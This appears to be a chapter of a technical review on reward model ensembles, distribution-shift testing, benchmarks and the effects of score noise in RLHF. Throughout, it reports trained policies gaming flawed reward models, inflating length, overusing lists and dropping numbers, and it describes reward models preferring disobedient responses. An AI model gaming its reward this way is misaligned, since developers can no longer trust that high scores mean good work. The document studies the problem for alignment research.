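If the models err in different ways, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five that had different pretraining seeds, and with ensembles of five that shared the same pretraining but had different fine-tuning seeds. They used a larger T5 reward model as a stand-in for the gold reward. On TL;DR, with the largest reward models selecting the best of 64 summaries, the selected summary beat one from the starting policy on 90.0% of prompts for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. On Helpfulness, with the best of 32 responses, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

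The choice of which models to combine mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. In most tests, the plain mean did as well as the median, the minimum or the mean minus one standard deviation. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

The ensembles differed more under reinforcement learning, particularly with weak reward models. On Helpfulness with the 220-million-parameter models, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025, which let the policy move further from its starting point. The larger model's score for the policy fell from 1.43 to −0.35 when a single reward model supplied the reward, and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble. With the pretraining ensemble, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

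The larger T5 model was trained on the same labels as the models it evaluated, so it probably shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those labels, to compare responses. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models. Its comparisons showed quality declining during reinforcement learning in more runs than the T5 scores did, which suggests that the T5 model's scores were too high. On XSum/NLI the ensembles helped little, perhaps because all the reward models there favoured very short summaries.

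### Flaws that the models have in common

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five ways in which the trained policies' writing differed from both the starting policy's writing and the labelled responses. The pretraining ensemble did not prevent any of them.

On Helpfulness, about 8% of the labelled responses were lists, with no visible difference between preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the policies' responses were lists with three of the five single reward models and with the ensemble. On TL;DR, summaries roughly doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post, with both the ensemble and its members. In the labelled comparisons, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones on average, but much shorter than the trained policies' summaries. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out most of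 their numbers, since this avoids getting the numbers wrong.

These statistics describe the policies' writing. Nobody asked people to rate the lists, and some may have been good answers. Still, the sixfold rise in lists is hard to explain as learning from the labels, because annotators didn't prefer that format.

The length example suggests why the models in an ensemble can all agree on responses far from their training data. Suppose annotators slightly preferred longer answers among those they read, and five reward models learned to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points for every ten extra words. A response 20 words longer than its rival then gains 0.16 to 0.24 points, and one 1,000 words longer gains 8 to 12. All five models still rank the longer response first, so their rank agreement is perfect. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, as a cautious ensemble might, still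 leaves a reward of 8.4 points for the extra 1,000 words.

Converting the gaps into probabilities makes the disagreement over the 1,000-word difference almost disappear. The five models' predictions range from 54% to 56% for the 20-word difference, but are all above 99.9% for the 1,000-word difference. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ensembles of classifiers estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy in training moves away from that boundary, into regions where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The variance of the raw gaps still grows in this example, which is a good reason to record it instead of the variance of the probabilities.

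Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the models' scores alone can rule out a shared error. Suppose five models all give lists 2 extra points. Lists may really be worth 2 points more, or all five models may overrate them by 2. The scores and every measure of disagreement are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence about quality can distinguish them. Adding more models doesn't remove a shared error either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training on its average converges to the policy that its mean reward favours, and that policy reflects any bias in the mean.

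Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for how much a partly redundant ensemble is worth. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. In their tests with public reward models, four were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than two.

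The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure errors against another learned judge. Any mistake by that judge shifts all four measured errors together, which looks exactly like shared error. Two judges with unrelated mistakes would solve this in theory, but the two they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is doubtful that either judge reliably measured quality on the open-ended prompts.

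Some flaws that reward models share come from the labels. All four reward models studied in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) were trained on the Skywork dataset, in which several superficial features are unevenly split between preferred and rejected responses. The paper suggests that reward models can turn this modest imbalance into a much stronger preference. Four models that learned from the same imbalance would then share that preference.

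### Whether disagreement marks the wrong answers

Even when reward models don't share a flaw, their disagreement may be a weak guide to individual mistakes. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) hoped to reduce labelling by asking annotators about the comparisons the models disagreed on most. They started every reward model from the same pretrained network, gave each a new random scoring layer, and trained it on a random half of the comparisons. On TL;DR summaries, 4,096 comparisons chosen for high disagreement improved accuracy no more than the same number chosen at random.

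To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels sampled from those predictions, so they could calculate the ensemble's exact error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with the best ensemble, of 42 models. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Some of the improvement with size is probably because three models estimate variance poorly, but 42 models should have largely removed that problem.

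Gleave and Irving suspected that the models in their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Later results with different pretraining seeds support this explanation. Gleave and Irving also found that the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on summaries, so a model can give sensible probabilities overall even if it gives little indication of which predictions are wrong.

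*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) measured the connection on more varied prompts. Its five models choose between two responses directly instead of scoring each one. All five start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and each learned from a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. The labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose preferences were treated as the true ones, so the results don't measure departures from human judgement.

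On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the variance of the five predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 where the ensemble was wrong and 0.0057 where it was right. As standard deviations, these are about 10 and 7.5 percentage points. The distribution was skewed, with a median variance of 0.0029 and values of at least 0.0447 in the top 1% of comparisons. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest.

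This relationship is useful for choosing what to relabel. But the ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, so the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of its mistakes. In random pairs of one wrong and one correct verdict, the wrong one had the higher variance 67% of the time. The distance between the ensemble's average prediction and 50% was a simpler and better measure, because the wrong verdict had the smaller distance 71% of the time.

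Average variance is also a poor way to compare error rates between two sets of responses. Formenti and colleagues trained one policy to write responses that the five reward models would agree about, and another to reply with alternatives that would make them disagree. On new prompts, training raised the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 34.3% on the untrained policies' comparisons to 19.4% on the trained policies' comparisons. The untrained policies were two copies of the same model, so they probably wrote many pairs of nearly equal quality, which are hard to rank correctly. Among the trained policies' comparisons, errors were still more common when variance was high, and the ensemble was wrong on 29.7% of those above the researchers' variance threshold.

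### Choosing what to vary

The result of the measurement depends on what differs between the models. Each row of the table describes one way to make them differ.

| What differs | Cost | What the disagreement reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring layer, on one shared network | Little more than one training run | Chance differences in the final weights | Anything caused by the network's features |
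| The fine-tuning seed | One reward model run per model | The effects of the random start and data order | Errors from the labels, and most of those from pretraining |
| The labels each model sees | One run per model, each with fewer labels | Also, luck in which comparisons the developers collected | Habits common to all the annotators, and most errors from pretraining |
| The pretraining seed | One pretraining run per model | Also, chance differences in what the network learned to represent | Errors from the labels |
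| The base model | One run per model, plus work to make the scores comparable | Also, preferences inherited from different base models | Errors from the labels, and habits common to all the base models |

Banerjee and colleagues' ten scoring layers, whose scores had variances of about 3 to 14, belong in the top row. Retraining with new fine-tuning seeds is the natural choice for most developers because they already have everything they need for the extra runs. The scores are unreliable if the retrained models disagree about the policy's responses, but agreement rules out only one source of error.

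Giving each model different labels can expose mistakes that come from a few unlucky comparisons, since models that saw other comparisons may not make them. But each model then learns from fewer labels. In the linear model, variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so five models trained on separate fifths of the data would each have about five times the label-sampling variance of a model trained on all of it. Training each model on a random half of the data, as Gleave and Irving did, would roughly double it. In their experiments, halving the labels made no statistically significant difference to how well disagreement between models predicted error.

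Researchers can't vary the pretraining seed themselves unless they can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 T5 models so that others could repeat the experiment, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

Publicly available base models are a cheaper source of variety, but their differences aren't random. Christian and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten leading reward models in which the choice between Llama and Gemma accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how they ranked single words. Christian and colleagues also compared the underlying chat models directly, and found that the preference for "Freedom" over "Love" separated Llama from Gemma in all 21 pairings, with a difference that generally grew with model size. An average over three Llama reward models and two Gemma ones would therefore lean towards Llama's values,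 and adding more models in the same proportion would not change that.

A mixed ensemble can also be difficult to train against. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. They left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, because these are complicated to use in training. A developer can still use the mixed ensemble to score a sample of the policy's finished responses. Large gaps between the scores from different families are a reason to have people check those responses.

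## Testing a reward model on responses its labels do not cover

Retrained reward models can agree about a response and all be wrong, so developers also need human labels on the kinds of text the reward model will score. Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside a random tenth of the comparisons and counting how many it orders correctly. Those comparisons come from the same kinds of prompts, source models and annotators as the training data, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

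### Building the test

A more useful test changes one thing at a time:

1. Split the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training set and the test set. This gives the baseline for familiar responses.
2. Leave out a whole domain, such as every legal question, then train on the rest and test on it.
3. Leave out a style, such as every comparison that includes a response of over 500 words.
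4. Leave out a source model, along with every comparison that includes one of its responses.
5. Sample responses from the current policy on its reinforcement learning prompts, and ask annotators to compare them.

Steps 2 to 4 each require a separate training run. Their results describe the training recipe rather than the final reward model, which developers normally train on all the data. Step 5 tests the final model on the text it will score. Some of the pairs in step 5 should include the policy's highest-scoring response to a prompt, since training reinforces those responses most. The labels for step 5 go out of date as the policy changes, so developers need new ones at later checkpoints.

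Each shift needs its own accuracy and calibration figures, because an average can hide one bad domain. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N comparisons into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\big|$$

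Here $|B_m|$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$. If the model's average confidence in a bin is 95% but it gets only 70% of the comparisons right, that bin contributes a mismatch of 25 points, weighted by its size. Overconfidence matters in training because the policy learns from the size of the score gaps. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a gap of about 3, but the gap should be only 0.85 if the model is right 70% of the time.

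Small test sets make shifts hard to detect. With 400 comparisons in each set, a drop from 72% to 66% is barely distinguishable from chance variation, because the 95% margin on the difference is about 6 points. With 1,600 in each set, the margin is about 3 points. Small test sets also make calibration estimates noisy. On 400 comparisons, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3 or 4 points, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance.

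### Translated prompts and translated responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of human comparisons of English summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human labels. The table gives averages over the three languages.

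| What the researchers translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, its confidence was about 87% on the English comparisons and about 86% with translated responses, although accuracy fell by 6.6 points. With translated prompts, confidence fell to about 81%, more than accuracy did, so calibration improved. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to poor translation, which can erase the difference between a good summary and a mediocre one.

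The small effect of translated prompts is only weak evidence that the reward model handles unfamiliar prompts well. Both responses share the prompt, so any effect it has equally on both scores cancels out when the scores are compared. LeVine and colleagues also found that accuracy fell less than they expected even when they replaced the prompts with random words. Judging whether a summary is faithful requires reading the original, so the reward model must have been judging many summaries largely on how well they were written.

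To vary the size of the shift, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with increasing probability. When the responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model became overconfident. With heavier garbling, confidence eventually fell to about the level of accuracy, so the model was better calibrated on the most garbled text than on normal English. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gives every comparison 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. The translated responses behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, a level at which the model was overconfident.

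A policy early in training also writes slightly unfamiliar text, so it may stay in that range for a long time or never leave it. LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent any real shift. A policy moves towards text that scores well. In the earlier example of a reward for length, confidence rose above 99.9% as responses got longer.

### Detecting unfamiliar text from the scores

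LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the shift without any labels. They borrowed the energy score, a method for spotting inputs unlike an image classifier's training data, and applied it to the two reward scores in a comparison:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}\big)$$

A higher energy is supposed to mean less familiar text. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen translated comparison has a higher energy than a randomly chosen English one. Random guessing would score 50%. The energy score reached 73% for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% for both. At the conventional threshold, which classifies 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified about 71% of the other group when only the responses were translated. The method detected translated text better than low confidence did, but it is too weak to filter individual responses.

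The method also has a more basic problem. A classifier's outputs tend to be large for inputs that resemble its training examples, but a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which changes the energy. In effect, the method flags pairs in which both responses score low.

This makes energy a poor monitor during reinforcement learning. Two responses with scores of 1 and 0 have an energy of −1.3. If training raises those scores to 5 and 4, the energy falls to −5.3 and the pair counts as more familiar, whether or not the responses deserve the higher scores. Methods that use the network's internal representation avoid this flaw, but they need access to the network, and LeVine and colleagues wanted a method that works from the scores alone.

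### Weak generalisation or a hard test

A low score on an unfamiliar dataset can mean that the reward model generalises badly, or that the labels there are hard for any model to predict. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on several others, so their results can distinguish the two explanations. The table gives the accuracy of their Gemma 2B reward models on three of the datasets. UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, HH-RLHF has human comparisons of an assistant's replies, and Chatbot Arena has votes from a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots.

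| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The UltraFeedback model lost 3 points on Arena votes, but the model trained on Arena votes did no better there, so the drop reflects harder labels. However, UltraFeedback is also about 15 times larger, which may have made up for a mismatch between the datasets. On HH-RLHF, the UltraFeedback model got 58.0%, against 70.4% for the model trained on that dataset, so it failed to generalise there. Developers can make the same comparison by training a second reward model on some labels from the shifted set.

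The study's main purpose was to compare ordinary reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A policy trained this way implies a reward of $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ for any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. On familiar comparisons, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar ones, it was more accurate in 95%, by about 3 points on average. Testing only on a random held-out set would not have revealed this difference.

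Lin and colleagues then tested two kinds of shift separately. For a response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write new responses, using versions from before and after preference training, and GPT-4 labelled the responses. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The ordinary reward model was better than the implied one in both cases, and it produced a better policy. Two further rounds of training on its own newly scored responses raised a Gemma 2B policy's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, and to 11.1% with the implied one.

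### Shifts that separate good answers from good imitations

Changing the topic is often too easy a test of a reward model. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories and tested reward models based on LLaMA, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Many of the shifts were extreme but benign. A reward model trained only on Python problems was 84% accurate on US history questions, and one trained on easy visual puzzles handled much harder ones fairly well.

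In other shifts, following the instructions conflicted with a habit that usually goes with it. In one, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. In another, the prompt told the model not to do something and mentioned a $100 reward for doing it. After ordinary training on instructions and answers, the reward model often preferred the disobedient response. It also favoured accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on these.

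Clymer and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the correct answers on only 66% of test examples, but agreed on 70% with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. They suggest, on evidence they call weak, that fine-tuning picks up features that were common in pretraining. This would fit the inherited preferences that Christian and colleagues found. The labels could also have taught the model the rule, since good answers in the training data were usually the more predictable ones, but the overlap between the model's mistakes and the rule's depended only weakly on how well the rule worked in training (a correlation of 0.2).

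They also compared results with what the base model could achieve, dividing accuracy after training on the source data by the accuracy achievable with up to 650 examples from the target. This ratio can look high even when little transfers, because random guessing already gets 50% accuracy. In the table above, going from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF gives 58.0/70.4, or 82%, but guessing would give 71%. Counting only the gain over guessing, the ratio is 39%.

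On the 15 shifts in the GENIES benchmark, high accuracy on familiar data did not predict good generalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% when the training and test data matched, while a method that judges responses using a direction in the network's internal activations averaged 86%. After a shift, the second method gained 12% over the predictability rule and fine-tuning gained 4%. The researchers chose these shifts partly because fine-tuning failed on them, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. The second method was still close to chance, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts.

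### Public benchmarks and altered inputs

Developers without the resources to build their own tests often start with a public benchmark. In RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, the reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, so a model is less likely to have already learned from them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because they had to choose among four responses instead of two. If its errors were independent, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would rank the right response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time.

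The best model in the results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5% but was much better at maths (89.8%, against Skywork's 77.6%). The Ties domain has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Training with a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would give the policy an arbitrary preference.

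A reward model's high benchmark score can depend on incidental features of the test, such as formatting. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to the original RewardBench that should not affect how the responses rank, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. In the benchmark's maths problems, the correct response always had its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. Some adversarial changes pushed models' accuracy below 50%. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer first under 18 of the 28 changes.

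Another approach is to label only the comparisons on which reward models disagree most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, had ten reward models score five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they selected the ten comparisons where the two models' score gaps differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better. This took 450 judgements instead of 10,000. On a sample of 200 comparisons, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

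The ranking differed greatly from that of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with the judge on 24.9% of its comparisons, while an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model came first with 91.6%. These percentages are relative, because when two reward models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the judge, and the ten figures average 50%. A score of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong on ordinary responses. In some published examples, the low-ranked models scored a shorter answer higher while the judge favored a more detailed one, so differences in how they treat length may explain part of the result. Like any method based on disagreement, this one misses errors that the models share.

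### Whether a benchmark score predicts a good policy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its top-scoring response to every prompt with another chosen at random, and trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model had written which answer.

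The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. On the usual Arena scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B, the largest in the experiment, produced policies that scored 1172 to 1176, no better than the original.

Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted these results. Accuracy on 16,038 human comparisons predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model's scores are poor. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

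Nine policies are a small sample for these conclusions, and the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measurements, so the correlation for the best one is probably an overestimate. They picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the RewardBench scores varied little and a negative correlation with them could easily be chance. DPO trained only on the original Llama's responses, so the reward models never had to score text from a policy that training had already changed.

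The evidence that accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness is strongest for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests for subtle errors and stylistic bias, also found that its scores rose with best-of-n gains on code and maths. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy was related to the quality of the final policy, more strongly for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, but that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Best-of-n is the easier case because every response comes from the unchanged starting policy.

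Malik and colleagues found that a very low test score predicted a poor policy after reinforcement learning, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they suited the policy being trained and its prompts. They advise developers to use the training recipe of a top reward model rather than the model itself. Razin and colleagues showed that training can also be slow with an accurate reward model if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

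Accuracy also weights every pair equally, while optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model orders 99 of 100 responses perfectly but puts the worst one on top. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%, yet best-of-100 sampling would return the worst response every time.

Human voters also reward some habits, such as writing at length. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just prefers longer answers. It matched 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B did. On pairs where one answer was verifiably correct and the other wrong, it picked the correct one 46% of the time. Comparing a reward model with a crude rule like this is an easy way to check how meaningful its accuracy is.

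In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, the reward model that did worse on the ordinary benchmark led to better responses. They trained one reward model normally and another to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The second was 2 to 6 points less accurate in all four categories of the original RewardBench, but more accurate on altered inputs in every category except safety. A Llama 3 70B judge preferred the second model's results, both when each model chose the best of 64 responses and when its choices were used for fine-tuning, in up to 59% of comparisons.

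Testing a reward model on the policy's training prompts seems to give a better indication of how much the policy will improve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared several measures of accuracy with the gain in gold reward after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain and was much less useful for predicting it than accuracy on the policy's own training prompts. The gold reward was a learned model, so some of this result may reflect what that model scores highly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests for the preferences of individual users, likewise reports that its scores are more closely linked to policy quality than scores on general benchmarks are.

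When a reward model writes out its reasoning before a verdict, the reasoning may be worth checking as well. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on a benchmark called HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also included a check of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. However, all the models were between 73% and 76% accurate, so accuracy varied too little to predict much.

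Which judge produces the better policy can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies using language models as judges, some off the shelf and some with extra training in judging. Among judges that reasoned before judging, the one with extra training produced a policy whose rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge. In a separate experiment, the judge checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a fixed test did not produce the best policy.

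## What score noise does to the policy being trained

A reward model's mistakes do damage only when something acts on its scores. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is the easiest case to calculate. It favours good responses, but also responses whose scores are too high by chance.

### Keeping the best of 64 responses

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. The scores then have variance $1+v$. If $m_n$ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score averages

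$$m_n\sqrt{1+v}$$

Only a fraction $1/(1+v)$ of the variance in scores comes from true differences, so a response with score $s$ has an average true reward of $s/(1+v)$. The winner's true reward therefore averages

$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

For n = 64, $m_n$ is about 2.34.

| Noise variance | Average winning score | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
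| 3 | 4.69 | 1.17 |

With a noise variance of 3, the highest-scoring of 64 responses has twice the score of the winner under perfect scoring, but only half its true reward. Noise accounts for three quarters of the score. With scores this noisy, a developer would have to sample about 400,000 responses to reach the true reward of 2.34 that 64 responses would give under perfect scoring.

Still, sampling more responses always helps here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, then selecting for ever higher scores raises true quality without limit, provided true quality is unbounded. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and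 the selected responses end up no better than average.

Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. This is reassuring about the tails, although the check covered whole scores and not the errors in them. They say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

### When the noise is larger on unfamiliar responses

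Noise that averages zero can make the result worse if it is larger for some responses than for others. Suppose 99% of responses are in a familiar style, where true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are in a style that annotators rarely saw. Their true reward is always −1, and their noise has a standard deviation of 3. The reward model's errors average zero in both styles, so they don't favour either one.

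| Responses sampled | Average winning score | Chance that the winner is in the unfamiliar style | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 46% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 97% | −0.9 |
| 100,000 | 8.7 | nearly 100% | −1.0 |

A set of 10 responses usually contains no unfamiliar ones. A set of 1,000 contains about ten, and each has a 6% chance of scoring above 3.6, which is about the score of the best familiar response. The true reward of the highest-scoring response peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 responses and then falls, while its score keeps rising.

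An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem. The reward model orders about 85% of familiar pairs correctly, and its overall accuracy would stay close to that because only 2% of random pairs include an unfamiliar response.

The KL-penalised objective behaves the same way. Its exact solution weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. For normal scores, the average true reward is 0.48 at a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 2 and 0.70 at 1. It drops to about 0 at 0.8 and to −1 at 0.5, because nearly every response is then in the unfamiliar style. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives a similar rise and fall for a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and researchers have measured the same pattern in real training runs.

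### Errors that are redrawn and errors that stay

During reinforcement learning, it matters a great deal whether the noise changes each time the policy is scored. Write a score as $r^{*} + \varepsilon$, the true reward plus an error. The average policy update then follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r^{*}+\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] \;=\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r^{*}] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

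Here $\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$ is the change to the policy's weights that makes response $y$ more likely. If each score has a fresh error with mean zero, the last term is zero and the policy improves its true reward on average, but the noise makes each update less precise. If the noise has a variance of 3 and the true reward has a variance of 1, an equally precise update takes roughly four times as many responses.

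With a single reward model the errors are fixed, so the last term becomes the gradient of the policy's average error, and training raises the error along with the true reward. In the example above, if the noise were redrawn each time a response was scored, the policy would learn to avoid the unfamiliar style, because those responses would average −1. But with fixed noise, some of them score 5 or more every time.

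Best-of-n doesn't benefit in the same way from redrawn noise, because it usually scores each response once and acts on that score.

A fixed error confined to one text has little effect on a real policy, which rarely writes exactly the same text twice. The dangerous errors affect many similar responses, which the policy can learn to produce. The excess weight on bullet points in the earlier one-feature example is an error of this kind.

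### What normalising the scores does to noise

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the average score for the prompt as its baseline and then divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Take a noise variance of 3 on a true variance of 1 again. The scores have a standard deviation of 2, so a response whose true reward is 1 above average gets an average advantage of 0.5, when clean scores would give it 1. The correlation between advantage and true reward is

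$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance}+\text{noise variance}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}} = 0.5$$

The advantages are as large as they would be with clean scores, but three quarters of their variance is noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores does the most harm on prompts where the responses hardly differ in true reward. With a noise variance of 0.25, the correlation between scores and true rewards is 0.89 for a prompt whose true rewards have a variance of 1, but only 0.20 for one whose true rewards have a variance of 0.01. The division gives both prompts advantages of the same typical size, so the second changes the policy about as much as the first, even though there is almost nothing to learn from it.

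*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for Bradley-Terry reward models and tests it. Removing the division raised win rates on two chat benchmarks and made the policy's responses more varied, but made little difference on tasks with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with noisy rewards, the squared error of a prompt's normalised gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the score spread.

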